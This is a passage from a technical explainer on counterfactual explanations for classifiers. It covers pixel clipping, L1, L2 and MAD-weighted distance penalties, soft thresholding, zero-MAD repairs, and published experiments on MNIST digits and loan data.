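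They compared the three approaches on 1,000 MNIST cases, using Adam throughout. With their best objective and a randomly chosen target class, all three always succeeded. The average L2 distance was 3.41 with clipping after each step, 3.47 with the change of variables and 4.11 with the clip inside the objective. The feared problem with momentum didn't show up in this comparison, and clipping after each step did slightly better than the change of variables, which they went on to adopt. With some weaker objectives, clipping after each step gave much larger distances than the change of variables, such as 15.06 against 3.22. But it also succeeded more often (74% against 44%), and the averages include only successes, so its average may have been raised by harder cases where the change of variables failed.

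### Capping in Wachter and colleagues' experiments

Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with tabular data. Their law school data record race as 0 for white and 1 for black. They used a squared L2 distance to search for changes that would give five students an average predicted grade, and the resulting race values were 0.3, 0.9, −0.3, −0.4 and −1.0. They note that work on adversarial examples generally caps values to "a sensible range such as [0,1]".

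Clipping would turn the three negative values into 0, but it would leave 0.3 and 0.9 because it allows any value between the limits, and those values mean nothing for a yes-or-no feature. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran the search twice, once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and kept the closer result. This works for one such feature, but each additional one doubles the number of runs. Pixels usually don't have this problem because intermediate greys are meaningful, though a picture limited to pure black and white would have it at every pixel.

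With race held fixed, the search under the same distance still gave nonsensical values for other features, including grade-point averages of −1.6 and 8.4. For their diabetes data, Wachter and colleagues capped the variables to the range seen in the training data. The counterfactuals typically changed only a few variables, but the search also used a distance penalty chosen to produce sparse changes, so the sparsity can't be attributed to the cap.

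On MNIST, limiting each pixel to its own range in the training set would be stricter than the usual clip. The search could not change a corner pixel that is black in every training image, so the specks in the corners would disappear. The limit would have less effect elsewhere, because a single training digit with a bright stroke through a pixel is enough to allow most values there.

### Legal pixels that don't make a digit

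A cap or clip applies to each pixel separately, but whether an image looks like a digit depends on how its pixels combine. With 256 brightness levels, there are about 10^1888 legal images of 784 pixels, and nearly all of them look like static. Wachter and colleagues argue that a counterfactual should come from a "possible world", and that this matters at least as much as being close to the original. Clipping rules out images with pixels darker than black, but it allows any combination of legal values.

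Kuriabov, Miller and Li (2026) point out in *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers* that changing few pixels can still leave isolated ones that look implausible. They use a penalty to favour changes to neighbouring pixels or to pixels near edges, which limiting the range of pixel values can't do.

Limiting pixel values to the legal range does not ensure that a counterfactual image looks like its new class. A clipped 4 that is classified as a 9 may still look to a person like a 4 with grey specks around it. Carlini and Wagner took one MNIST picture of each digit and searched for versions that the network would assign to each of the other nine classes. Every result had legal pixel values, even after rounding, and in their judgement almost all were visually indistinguishable from the original digit. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions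 with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) describes standard gradient-based searches for counterfactual images as prone to producing adversarial examples.

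## Distance penalties and the pattern of edits

Clipping keeps each pixel within an allowed range but doesn't penalize changes inside that range. A distance penalty makes the objective worse as the image moves further from the original. How the penalty grows with the size of a change largely determines whether the search makes many small edits or a few large ones.

Each distance penalty is a sum over all pixels. A pixel that changes by r adds r² to the squared L2 distance and |r| to the L1 distance. Any change, however small, adds 1 to L0, which counts changed pixels. The elastic net mixes L1 and squared L2, so the pixel adds β|r| + r², where β sets the weight of the L1 part.

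| Edit | Squared L2 | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pixels change by 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 pixels change by 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Squared L2 spreads the edit across many pixels because it barely penalizes small changes. When a pixel goes from black to white, the last 0.01 of the change adds about 200 times as much to the penalty as the first. L1 adds the same amount for both, so the way to keep the penalty lowest is to keep changing the pixel with the most effect on the score until it reaches a limit. L0 adds a fixed penalty when a pixel changes at all, and changing that pixel further adds nothing.

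### The linear example under L1

In the linear example, the score has to rise by 2. A strong pixel, with a weight of 0.10, raises it by 0.10 per unit of L1 distance, and any other pixel raises it by at most 0.05. Without clipping, the L1 penalty would allow a single strong pixel to produce the whole increase by changing by 20, though white is only 1. With clipping, each strong pixel can add at most 0.10 to the score, so 20 of them change from black to white.

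| Penalty, with clipping | Pixels changed | Size of each change | L1 distance | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 417 | 0.071 or 0.141 | 32.9 | 1.68 |
| L1 (one of many solutions) | 20 | 1 | 20 | 4.47 |
| Elastic net, β of 0.8 or more | 50 | 0.4 | 20 | 2.83 |
| L0 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 4.47 |

So which picture is closest to the original depends on the distance used. The picture with 20 white pixels is closer than the one with 417 faint changes under L1, but much further away under L2.

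The L1 solution isn't unique. Changing any 20 of the 50 strong pixels by 1 gives an L1 distance of 20, and there are about 47 trillion ways to choose them. Changing all 50 by 0.4 gives the same distance. The elastic net selects the even change across all 50, because it has the smallest L2 distance of these solutions. If β is below 0.8, the L2 term is strong enough that the weaker pixels change too.

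*On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (Artelt and Hammer, 2019) describes how, for a linear classifier, L1 distance turns the search into a linear program (a linear objective with linear constraints) and L2 distance turns it into a quadratic program. A weighted L1 distance, such as one that divides each change by the pixel's median absolute deviation (MAD), also gives a linear program. A linear program that has a solution always has one at a corner of the allowed region. At such a corner, every changed pixel in a clipped picture, except at most one, is fully black or white.

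Like the prediction loss, these penalties don't depend on where a pixel is, so the L1 edit could look like part of a pen stroke or like 20 scattered white specks.

### Soft thresholding

An L1 penalty can leave most pixels exactly as they were, but the search needs a suitable step to achieve this. Proximal methods divide each step into two parts. They take an ordinary gradient step on the smooth terms of the objective, such as the prediction loss, which gives each pixel a proposed total change v from its original value. They then replace v with the r that minimises

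½(r − v)² + t · |r|

where t is the step size times the penalty weight, αλ. The first term keeps r close to the proposal, and the other is the price of the change.

For positive r, the slope of this expression is r − v + t. It is zero at r = v − t, which is positive only if v is greater than t. For negative r, the same reasoning gives r = v + t, which requires v to be below −t. If v lies between −t and t, the expression rises in both directions from zero, so the best choice is r = 0. The three cases combine into one formula, known as soft thresholding:

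r = sign(v) · max(|v| − t, 0)

With t = 0.005, a proposed change of 0.030 becomes 0.025, one of −0.012 becomes −0.007, and one of 0.004 becomes exactly 0.

Replacing t · |r| with t · r² gives r = v/(1 + 2t), which shrinks every change by about 1% when t = 0.005 but never reduces one to zero. An L0 penalty gives hard thresholding, which leaves a change alone if its size exceeds √(2t), here 0.1, and otherwise removes it.

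FISTA, short for fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, combines soft thresholding with momentum. After each thresholded step, it continues some way in the direction of the last move before computing the next gradient. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, use FISTA with an elastic net. They leave the L1 term out of the objective they differentiate and instead set every change smaller than β to zero.

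### Tiny changes that ordinary gradient descent leaves behind

With ordinary gradient descent, the L1 penalty returns a changed pixel to exactly its original value only by coincidence. The slope of |r| is 1 or −1 however small r is, so the penalty moves each changed pixel back by αλ at every step. If αλ is 0.005, a pixel has changed by 0.003, and the classifier's slope for it is negligible, the next step takes the change to −0.002 and the one after that takes it back to 0.003. Reducing the step size during the search makes the remaining changes smaller but doesn't remove them.

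The penalty also fails at the start of the search, where r = 0. The slope of |r| is undefined there, and software libraries usually set it to 0. The penalty therefore has no effect on the first step, and every pixel for which the rest of the loss has a non-zero slope moves away from its original value. Clipping undoes some of these changes on a black background. If a pixel falls to −0.002, clipping resets it to exactly 0, but the next step may brighten it again.

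The reported share of changed pixels then depends on what counts as a change. *FCx* (2026) counts every difference, while *GradCFA* (2026) counts only differences of at least ε, a threshold the user chooses. Suppose 50 pixels have changed by 0.4, and the other 734 have leftover changes of 0.002. The share is 100% without a threshold and 6.4% with ε = 0.01. One brightness level in an ordinary image file, about 0.004, is a natural threshold for pictures, but the same threshold has to be used for every method in a comparison.

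The count of changes doesn't work as a penalty in a gradient search because it is flat everywhere except for a jump at zero, so its slope gives the search no direction. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) also rules out the count for gradient-based searches, but on the grounds that it is non-convex. That reason is not enough, since the prediction loss of a neural network is usually non-convex too, and gradient descent can still reduce it.

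Kuriabov and colleagues avoid this problem by smoothing the jump. In their soft count, a change of r counts as 2/(1 + e^(−10|r|)) − 1, which is 0.05 for a change of 0.01, 0.46 for 0.1 and 0.99 for 0.5. Their penalty multiplies together the soft counts of the two pixels in a pair and weights each pair separately, so it can take the relation between the two pixels into account.

### A sparse search with a plausibility term

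Proximal methods can handle the jump directly. *S-CFE* (Sadiku, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) minimises the sum of the squared L2 distance, a classification loss, a sparsity penalty, and a term that is lower for pictures that are more likely for the target class. One version of that term uses a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped distributions fitted to the training pictures. Each iteration takes a gradient step on the smooth terms, applies a proximal step for the sparsity penalty and the allowed range, and then adds momentum.

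The user can replace the sparsity penalty with a cap of m changed pixels. The proximal step then clips the picture, keeps the m changes that do the most to keep it close to the gradient step's proposal, and undoes the rest. The published formula sets the remaining entries to 0, which restores the original pixels only if the entries represent changes rather than brightness values.

A cap can also be too tight. In the linear example, 20 strong pixels are just enough to reach the boundary. With a cap of 19, the score can rise by only 1.9, and the probability stops at 0.475.

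Sadiku and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 MNIST digits with a convolutional network and the Gaussian mixture term. When the search could change at most 25 pixels, it reached the target class for 99.1% of the digits. With an L1 penalty, it changed 115 pixels on average, or 15% of the picture. With a penalty on the square root of each change, which falls between L0 and L1, it changed 77. Both penalties reached the target class about as often as the 25-pixel cap. Changing 25 pixels is therefore usually enough for this network, but 25 was a chosen limit and may not be the minimum. The averages of 115 and 77 depend on the penalty weights as well as on the shape of the penalty.

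The reported L2 distances are harder to interpret. The average for the capped search is 6.74, but the L2 distance between two 25-pixel images with values from 0 to 1 can't exceed 5. The reported figure may be a squared distance or use another scale, so it isn't comparable with the distances in the linear example.

Sparser pictures weren't consistently more plausible. Sadiku and colleagues measured plausibility with the local outlier factor, which is near 1 when a picture's surroundings are about as crowded as its neighbours' and higher for an outlier. With a plausibility term based on the Gaussian mixture, the capped search scored 1.21 and L1 scored 1.47. With one based on nearest neighbours, the capped search scored 1.30, and the square-root penalty, which changed about three times as many pixels, scored 1.20. In their illustration of a 9 becoming a 4, sparsity alone gave pictures that resembled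 adversarial examples, plausibility alone gave unrealistic ones, and combining the two gave the best ones.

### Choosing λ

With an L1 penalty and soft thresholding, an unchanged pixel starts to move only if the slope of the prediction loss with respect to that pixel exceeds λ. Under cross-entropy, the slope is the pixel's weight times 1 − f, where f is the target probability. In the linear example, f starts at 0.12, so the slope is 0.088 for a strong pixel and 0.044 for a weak one. The table shows the effect of λ when the search uses clipping and stops once f exceeds 0.5.

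| λ | Result |
|---|---|
| Above 0.088 | No pixel moves |
| 0.05 to 0.088 | Strong pixels brighten, but f never exceeds 0.5 |
| 0.044 to 0.05 | Only the 50 strong pixels change, and the class changes |
| 0.025 to 0.044 | Weak pixels move too, then start to return |
| Below 0.025 | 417 pixels change |

At λ = 0.07, for example, the search stalls at f = 0.30, where the slope for a strong pixel has fallen to 0.07 and balances the penalty. At λ = 0.001, the resulting picture is almost the same as with clipping alone. Only a narrow range of λ gives a valid picture in which the weak pixels never change, and where that range lies depends on the starting image, the classifier and the required probability. Theobald and colleagues' searches failed at larger λ because the penalty was too heavy.

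Van Looveren and Klaise describe the same difficulty, but their weight c multiplies the prediction loss, so a small c corresponds to a large λ here. If c is too small, the L1 term cancels the changes, and if it is too large, the result is no longer sparse. With only the prediction loss and the elastic net, their search took an average of 13 seconds and about 5,200 gradient steps per MNIST picture, with most of the time spent finding a good range for c. They judged the results sparse but uninterpretable. In their example, the counterfactual for a 2 still looked more like a 2 than a 0.

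Seldon's automated search for the largest workable λ tries another value after 50 consecutive steps that produce no counterfactual, or 50 consecutive steps that each produce one. It stores every valid counterfactual it finds and returns the one with the smallest L1 distance.

Seldon's MNIST example, which turns a 7 into a 9, allows ten values of λ with up to 1,000 gradient steps each. It also limits pixel values to the range found in the training data. The default limits are minus and plus ten billion, which in effect means no clipping.

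The search can try values of λ as low as 0.0000000001. Very small values are necessary because the squared loss is very flat near a target of 1. For a two-class network at f = 0.99, the slope of the loss with respect to the score is only about 0.0002, so a pixel that affects the score at a rate of 0.1 can stay at its new value only if λ is below 0.00002. A larger λ may still produce a valid picture if the search briefly overshoots, because Seldon stores pictures along the way, but the search can't settle there.

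According to Seldon's documentation, the L1 distance should make the result sparse. But the software differentiates the whole loss, including the L1 term. If the search then takes ordinary gradient steps, many of the "unchanged" pixels will probably have tiny changes.

### Exact solutions for a decision tree

A gradient search may produce scattered edits because of the distance penalty or because it stopped at a poor solution. *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, 2021) avoids this ambiguity by using a classifier for which the closest counterfactual can be computed exactly.

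A decision tree sends a picture through a series of yes-or-no tests until it reaches a leaf, which gives the class. In an oblique tree, each test compares a weighted sum of the pixels with a threshold, so the pictures that reach a leaf fill a region with flat sides. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada find the picture closest to the original within each leaf of the target class, using linear programming for L1 distance and quadratic programming for L2, and keep the closest of these. For MNIST, they used a tree with a test error of 5.2% and limited pixels to values from 0 to 1.

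The L1 penalty produced large changes to a few pixels, while L2 produced small changes to most pixels. In both cases the locations were arbitrary, and the altered digit was barely distinguishable from the original. The average L1 distance was 2.85, about the same as turning three pixels from black to white. Because the solutions were exact, better optimisation under the same penalty could not have produced a closer image. This is good evidence that the penalty affects the pattern of edits, though only for one kind of classifier.

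They also repeated the search while holding at 0 the 69 pixels that are black in every training image, and the average distances did not change. The tree apparently did not use those pixels, perhaps because its training included an L1 penalty, which can shrink unused weights to zero. Training can therefore prevent the specks that a linear classifier can produce in the corners.

### Penalties that link neighbouring pixels

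Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada then tried a penalty that depends on position. It adds up the squared changes of all the pixels, then subtracts half the product of the changes for each pair of pixels that touch horizontally or vertically. The penalty is 2 for two separate pixels that each brighten by 1, 1.5 if the two are neighbours, and 2.5 if one neighbour brightens by 1 and the other darkens by 1. For twenty isolated white pixels it is 20, but for a white stroke two pixels wide and ten long it is 6.

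Away from the image border, this penalty equals a quarter of the sum of squared differences between the changes to neighbouring pixels. It therefore comes mainly from the edges of an edit and very little from its interior.

The new edits formed local groups. But Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada also required each search to only add ink or only erase it, which prevents a mixture of brighter and darker pixels whatever the penalty. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this constraint from that of the penalty. The pictures were still hard to tell from the originals and didn't look like the target class, so they could count as adversarial examples. When Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada instead picked the nearest real digit that the tree assigned to the target class, the result was clearly recognisable, but the average squared L2 distance rose from 0.63 to 53.5.

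Total variation is a similar penalty that adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels instead of the squared ones. For the change in the picture, it is 80 for the twenty isolated pixels and 24 for the stroke. The two penalties differ in the same way as L1 and L2. If a change fades from 1 to 0 over four equal steps, the squared differences add up to 0.25, compared with 1 for a single jump, so the squared penalty favours blurred edges. Total variation is 1 in both cases, so it allows a sharp pen stroke. It also favours compact shapes, since a stroke one pixel wide and twenty long would have a total variation of 42. It doesn't indicate where the stroke in a 9 should go.

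*SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026), a method that edits photographs with a generative model, uses a mask because L1 and L2 penalties can't confine an edit to one area. It blurs the map of absolute pixel changes and restores the original wherever the blurred change is below a threshold. This resembles hard thresholding, except that whether a pixel's change is kept also depends on how much its neighbours changed. An isolated change tends to be removed, while a change of the same size within a larger edit remains.

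*Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) replaces the pixel distance with one based on a network's internal activations. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) combines a sparse search with a classifier trained to resist adversarial changes.

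## The MAD-weighted penalty

A plain L1 penalty weights all pixels equally, so a change of 0.1 adds the same amount in a corner that is black in every training picture as in the middle of the digit, where real pictures differ widely. The MAD-weighted penalty divides each pixel's change by its median absolute deviation (MAD), which measures how much the pixel varies across the training pictures, so changes add less to the penalty where real pictures vary more.

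### Computing the MAD of one pixel

To compute a pixel's MAD, take its value in every training picture and find the median. Then find how far each value lies from that median. The MAD is the median of these distances:

MAD_k = median over i of |x_ik − m_k|

Here x_ik is the value of pixel k in picture i, and m_k is the median of that pixel's values.

Suppose a pixel has the values 0.10, 0.12, 0.13, 0.15, 0.16, 0.19 and 0.20 in seven training pictures. The median is the fourth value, 0.15. The distances from it, in order of size, are 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.05, and the MAD is their median, 0.03. If an outlier of 1.00 replaces the 0.20, the largest distance becomes 0.85, but the MAD is still 0.03.

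| Largest value | Median | MAD | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.034 |
| 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The standard deviation grows about ninefold, because it squares each value's distance from the mean.

For normally distributed data, the MAD is 0.6745 times the standard deviation. Wikipedia's *Median absolute deviation* derives this factor from the middle half of the normal distribution, and the software package casper divides the MAD by 0.6745 to make it comparable to the standard deviation. This rescaling doesn't matter for the penalty, since dividing every MAD by the same number has the same effect as changing λ.

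Statisticians call the MAD robust because outliers barely affect it. This meaning is unrelated to the one used for classifiers, where "robust" means rarely fooled by adversarial examples. A search with a MAD-weighted penalty can still end at an adversarial example.

### The penalty and the reasons for it

The penalty adds up the weighted changes of all the pixels:

d(x, x') = Σ_k |x'_k − x_k| / MAD_k

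A change of 0.30 adds 1 to the distance if the pixel's MAD is 0.30, but 15 if the MAD is 0.02. The absolute value concentrates the edit in a few pixels, as in plain L1, and dividing by the MAD influences which ones. With soft thresholding, each pixel gets its own threshold, αλ/MAD_k, which is 15 times as high for a pixel with a MAD of 0.02 as for one with a MAD of 0.30.

Wachter and colleagues chose L1 because it tends to leave most features unchanged. The weights let features that vary widely in the data also vary in the counterfactual, and they preferred the MAD to the standard deviation because outliers affect it less. DiCE's *Advanced options to customize Counterfactual Explanations*, a guide to a counterfactual software library, gives the same reason for dividing by the MAD by default. Balasubramanian and colleagues, who applied the penalty to MNIST pixels, expected it to encourage sparse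 changes and discourage changes to features with low variance.

Another advantage is that the units cancel. If a lender records incomes in pence instead of pounds, the changes and the MAD both become 100 times as large, and the penalty stays the same. This doesn't help with pixels, which already share one scale. Resistance to outliers also matters less for pixels, since valid values lie between 0 and 1. For images, the main reason to use the weights is therefore the idea that a search should edit the pixels that vary.

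### The law-school results

Wachter and colleagues' law-school data show why scale matters. In the first version of their article, from 2017, they look for what would give each of four students an average predicted grade, which is 0 on the scale used. The following results are from the search that allowed only 0 or 1 for race, and race stays at 0 in all of them. Each cell gives the entrance exam score, then the grade-point average.

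| Predicted grade | Original | Unscaled L2 | L2 scaled by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.19 | 30.5, 3.3 | 31.2, 4.4 | 33.0, 3.3 |
| 0.26 | 36, 3.9 | 38.2, 1.2 | 32.3, 3.8 |
| 0.11 | 36, 2.6 | 35.4, 1.8 | 34.1, 2.6 |
| 0.11 | 36, 2.7 | 35.4, 1.8 | 34.0, 2.7 |

Unscaled L2 gives the same weight to a change of one grade point as to a change of one exam point, although grade-point averages have a much smaller range. For the second student, the counterfactual found with unscaled L2 lowers the average from 3.9 to 1.2, a drastic change for a student but only 2.7 units of distance. After scaling, almost all of the change is in the exam score.

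L2 probably still changes both features after scaling, even though the results look sparse. For the first student, the unscaled search raised the grade-point average by 1.1 and the exam score by 0.7. If the network is roughly linear nearby, L2 changes each feature in proportion to its effect on the prediction, so a grade point affects the prediction about 1.6 times as much as an exam point. Scaling multiplies each feature's share of the change by its variance. If exam scores had ten times the standard deviation of grade-point averages, raising the exam score by 2.5 would raise the average by only about 0.04, which is too small to show in a table with one decimal place.

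The 2018 revision adds results for L1 weighted by the MAD, for a different set of five students. The grade-point average stays the same for all five. For three, only the exam score changes, from 39.0 to 34.0, from 48.0 to 32.4 and from 18.3 to 34.9. For the other two, whom the data record as black, the exam score rises from 28.0 to 33.5 and from 28.5 to 35.8, and race also changes to white. The network's predictions therefore seem to depend on race.

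Later papers often cite the article as a 2017 work when they use the MAD, but the first version describes only a plain L1 distance, which it applies to the diabetes data. Both versions give an insulin level of 154.3 for the first person. This value could stay the same even if the penalty changed, because when only one feature changes, the classifier determines how far it has to move, whatever that feature's weight in the penalty.

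### The linear example with MAD weights

In the linear example, changing a pixel by r in the helpful direction raises the score by |w| · |r| and adds |r|/MAD to the penalty. The search therefore favours the pixels with the highest |w| · MAD, whereas plain L1 favours those with the highest |w|.

Suppose that background pixels have a MAD of 0.02 and white stroke pixels have a MAD of 0.30. Multiplying the size of a pixel's weight by its MAD gives 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002 for a strong background pixel and 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015, or 7.5 times as much, for a white pixel with a weight of −0.05. The search therefore changes the white pixel first, even though it has half the effect on the classifier. Turning one such pixel black raises the classifier's score by 0.05, so raising the score by 2 takes 40 of them.

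The next table separates the effect of L1 from the effect of the weights. All four searches use clipping, and each L1 row shows one of many equally good solutions.

| Penalty | 50 strong background pixels | 292 weak background pixels that can help | 75 white pixels that can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | All rise by 0.141 | All rise by 0.071 | All fall by 0.071 |
| L2, changes divided by MAD | All rise by 0.005 | All rise by 0.002 | All fall by 0.52 |
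| L1 | 20 turn white | No change | No change |
| L1, changes divided by MAD | No change | No change | 40 turn black |

With either distance, the weights move the edit from the background to the stroke. But weighted L2 still changes 417 pixels, most of them imperceptibly. Only the L1 versions leave the pixels outside the edit exactly as they were.

Compared with plain L1, the MAD weights double both the number of changed pixels and the raw L1 distance from 20 to 40, while the weighted distance falls from 20/0.02 = 1,000 to 40/0.30 = 133. So the MAD weights can make an edit less sparse, even though papers often present the penalty as a way to get sparse changes. The edit erases 40 of the digit's 150 white pixels and adds none across the open top, so it doesn't turn the 4 into a 9.

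The weights also make λ easier to choose in this example. With cross-entropy, an unchanged pixel starts to move only if the slope of the loss exceeds λ/MAD. The strong background pixels therefore move only when λ is below 0.0018, while changes to the white pixels can switch the class at any λ below 0.0075. Between these values, which differ by a factor of about four, the class changes and the background stays black. Under plain L1, λ had to lie between 0.044 and 0.05 for the class to change with only the strong pixels moving.

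### When the MAD is zero

A pixel that is black in more than half of the training pictures has a MAD of zero. For example, the values 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0 have a median of 0, so their distances from the median are the values themselves, and the median distance is also 0. This pixel varies a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.43, yet it has the same MAD as a corner pixel that is always black. If one of the four zeros were 0.3 instead, the MAD would rise from 0 to 0.3.

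The penalty then divides by zero. At the start of the search no pixel has changed, so the pixel's term is 0/0, which is "not a number" in floating-point arithmetic. Any sum that includes this term is also "not a number", so without a fix the search fails at the first step.

At least 62% of the pixel positions in MNIST, or about 485 of the 784, have a MAD of zero. A position can have a MAD above zero only if at least half of the pictures have a non-zero value there. Since 19.1% of all pixel values are non-zero, at most 38.2% of positions can meet this condition.

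Some of those positions may be the most informative. Suppose that half the training pictures are 4s and half are 9s, and that a pixel across the open top of the 4 is black in every 4 and bright in 80% of the 9s. It is black in 60% of all pictures, so its MAD is zero, although it distinguishes the two digits well.

Yes-or-no features have the same problem. Unless the values are split evenly between 0 and 1, more than half are the same, and the MAD is zero. Race is a yes-or-no feature in the law-school data, so the formula alone almost certainly can't give a weight for the race changes in Wachter and colleagues' results.

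### Ways to repair the formula

Several repairs are possible, and they can lead to opposite edits. The next table shows how much each adds to the penalty when a pixel changes by 1. The middle column is for the seven values above.

| Repair | Always black | Black in 4 of 7 pictures | MAD of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze pixels with zero MAD | Cannot change | Cannot change | 3.3 |
| Add 0.001 to every MAD | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.3 |
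| Replace zero with 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Replace zero with the standard deviation | Still undefined | 2.3 | 3.3 |

Freezing is consistent with the formula, since the penalty grows without limit as the MAD approaches zero. It prevents specks in the corners, but also prevents the search from closing the top of the 4 if the pixels there have a MAD of zero. If all 634 black pixels in the linear example were frozen, the search could reach the boundary only by erasing parts of the stroke. It would succeed, because the 75 helpful white pixels can raise the score by up to 3.75. With only 30 of them, the maximum increase would be 1.5, and no counterfactual would exist.

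Adding a small constant to the MAD has nearly the same effect, but the search can still change a background pixel if nothing else works. In the linear example with a background MAD of zero, a strong background pixel becomes the better choice once the constant exceeds 0.30. A very small constant makes the penalty so steep that ordinary gradient descent can overshoot. If αλ is 0.0001 and the constant is 0.001, each step moves a changed pixel back by 0.1, which can take it past its original value. Soft thresholding avoids the overshoot.

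Replacing a MAD of zero with 1 reverses the purpose of the weights. The MAD of values between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.5, so changing a pixel that never varies incurs a smaller penalty than changing one that does by the same amount. In the linear example, this would bring back the 20 white background pixels of plain L1. The substitution is less harmful for a feature with large values, such as income in pounds, where a MAD of 1 would be tiny.

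The standard deviation distinguishes the two kinds of pixel, because it is zero only when a pixel has the same value in every picture. Freezing such a pixel is reasonable, since the training pictures contain no other value for it. The average distance from the median, instead of the median distance, would also work and is 0.36 for the seven values. Outliers affect both measures, but pixel values are bounded, which limits the effect. Using either measure for every pixel would also avoid mixing two measures of spread in one penalty.

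Published methods differ in how they handle MADs of zero. DiCE replaces a MAD of zero or less with what its documentation calls "a practical value". It also warns the user about invalid MADs before a gradient search with inverse-MAD weights. If the practical value were 1 and the features ran from 0 to 1, constant features would carry the smallest penalty for a given change. Seldon's search doesn't have this problem because it uses a plain L1 distance.

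Artelt and Hammer require every weight to be a positive number, which rules out 1/0. They mention that setting all the weights to 1 removes the need for the training data, but this turns the penalty back into plain L1. Balasubramanian and colleagues print the MAD formula and apply it to digits without saying how they handle a MAD of zero. Their results are hard to attribute to the formula, because the unstated fix could have made background pixels either nearly impossible or very easy to change.

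### One pixel at a time

Even with a good repair, the penalty treats each pixel separately, as plain L1 does, so it doesn't distinguish a stroke from scattered dots. It can even favour combinations of pixel values that never occur in the training data. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are both black in half of the training pictures and both white in the other half. Each has a MAD of 0.5. Starting from a picture in which both are black, turning one white adds 2 to the penalty, and turning both white adds 4. If changing one is enough to change the class, the search will favour that result, even though no training picture has one black and one white. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the penalty as encouraging counterfactuals that resemble the training data, but this can be true only of pixels considered one by one.

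Wachter and colleagues, however, proposed the MAD-weighted distance as a sensible first choice, to be refined for the subject and the task. In *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations*, Mc Grath, Costabello and colleagues (2018) refined it for loan applications with 22 features by multiplying each term of the penalty by a further weight. In one version, the weights favoured features strongly related to loan decisions across the whole dataset. In another, they favoured features that tended to differ between the applicant and the 20 most similar applicants with the desired outcome.

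They tested both versions on 5,000 applications and four classifiers. With logistic regression, the average number of changed features fell from 4.86 to 3.95 in the first version and to 4.71 in the second. With a small neural network, it fell from 8.88 to 8.34 in the first and to 8.45 in the second. Across the four classifiers, the first version reduced the number by 11.2% on average. The choice of classifier had a much larger effect, since the average under the original MAD penalty ranged from 1.5 to 8.88 features.

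Counting changed features makes sense for a loan applicant, who has to read and act on each change. It is less useful for an image of a digit, where a convincing new stroke may require dozens of pixels to change together. Mc Grath and colleagues' extra weights also apply to one feature at a time, so they would not help the search distinguish a stroke from scattered dots in an image. Making that distinction requires a term that compares pixels with each other, such as Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's penalty on differences between neighbouring changes.

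## A measured comparison on handwritten digits

Most of the arithmetic so far comes from an invented linear classifier. Balasubramanian and colleagues compared plain pixel descent, clipping and the MAD-weighted penalty on a real convolutional network.

### The experiment

They trained the network to distinguish 4s from 9s in MNIST, then searched for counterfactuals of the opposite class with a target probability of 0.5. They applied every method to the same trained classifier. Besides the three pixel searches, they tested Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method, explained below, and their own method, Latent-CF. Latent-CF adjusts an autoencoder's compressed code instead of the pixels, and they ran it with both an ordinary autoencoder and a variational one.

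They measured plausibility pixel by pixel. For each of the 784 positions, they collected the brightness values in pictures of the target class and fitted a curve by kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on every observed value and adds up the bumps. The curve is high at common values and low at rare ones. A counterfactual's score is the average height of the 784 curves at its pixel values, so higher is better. The other two measures are the share of pixels changed and the time per picture.

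| Method | Density | Pixels changed | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pixel descent | 0.1048 | 96.9% | 0.317 |
| With clipping | 0.1121 | 60.0% | 0.394 |
| With MAD penalty | 0.1314 | 46.5% | 0.407 |
| Prototype method | 0.1294 | 15.5% | 7.3 |
| Latent-CF | 0.1326 | 29.7% | 1.380 |
| Latent-CF, variational | 0.1332 | 29.4% | 1.298 |

Plain descent changed about 760 of the 784 pixels. Clipping, which blocks roughly half of the background edits, reduced the number to 470 but raised the density only slightly. The MAD penalty reduced it to 365 and raised the density almost four times as much as clipping did.

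Balasubramanian and colleagues also map where each method changed the brightness. Plain descent and clipping make small changes across most of the picture, including the edges. The prototype method makes limited changes to the digit but adds stray pixels near the borders. Latent-CF changes only pixels around the digit. The researchers attribute this to the autoencoder's tendency to leave the black border unchanged.

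### The same methods on six loan features

They repeated the comparison on 1,000 loan applications that a second classifier predicted would end in default. Each application had six features: debt-to-income ratio, loan amount, interest rate, income, credit score, and a term of either 36 or 60 months. The three simple searches had identical scores, with a density of 0.0387 and a share of 83.3%. The share was five features out of six because all three searches always changed the five continuous features and never the term. The sizes of the changes also agreed to within about one percentage point. On average, each search lowered the loan amount by 37%, raised income by 58% or 59%, and raised the credit score by 11%.

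Balasubramanian and colleagues attribute most of the difference between the loan and digit results to the number of dimensions. With hundreds of pixels, a search can fool the classifier through many small changes, but with six features it has to change some of them a lot. The large changes to the loans fit this explanation. The share of features changed doesn't help test it, since plain descent changed nearly all of them in both experiments.

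Digits and loans also differ in other ways, and the authors suggest testing tabular data with more features to separate the effects of dimension and structure. *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) provides some evidence from tabular data, where a search in the style of Wachter and colleagues changed 61.6 features on average, nearly all of those available. Dense edits therefore don't require an image, but this search used a squared L2 penalty, which spreads changes across features regardless of the data type.

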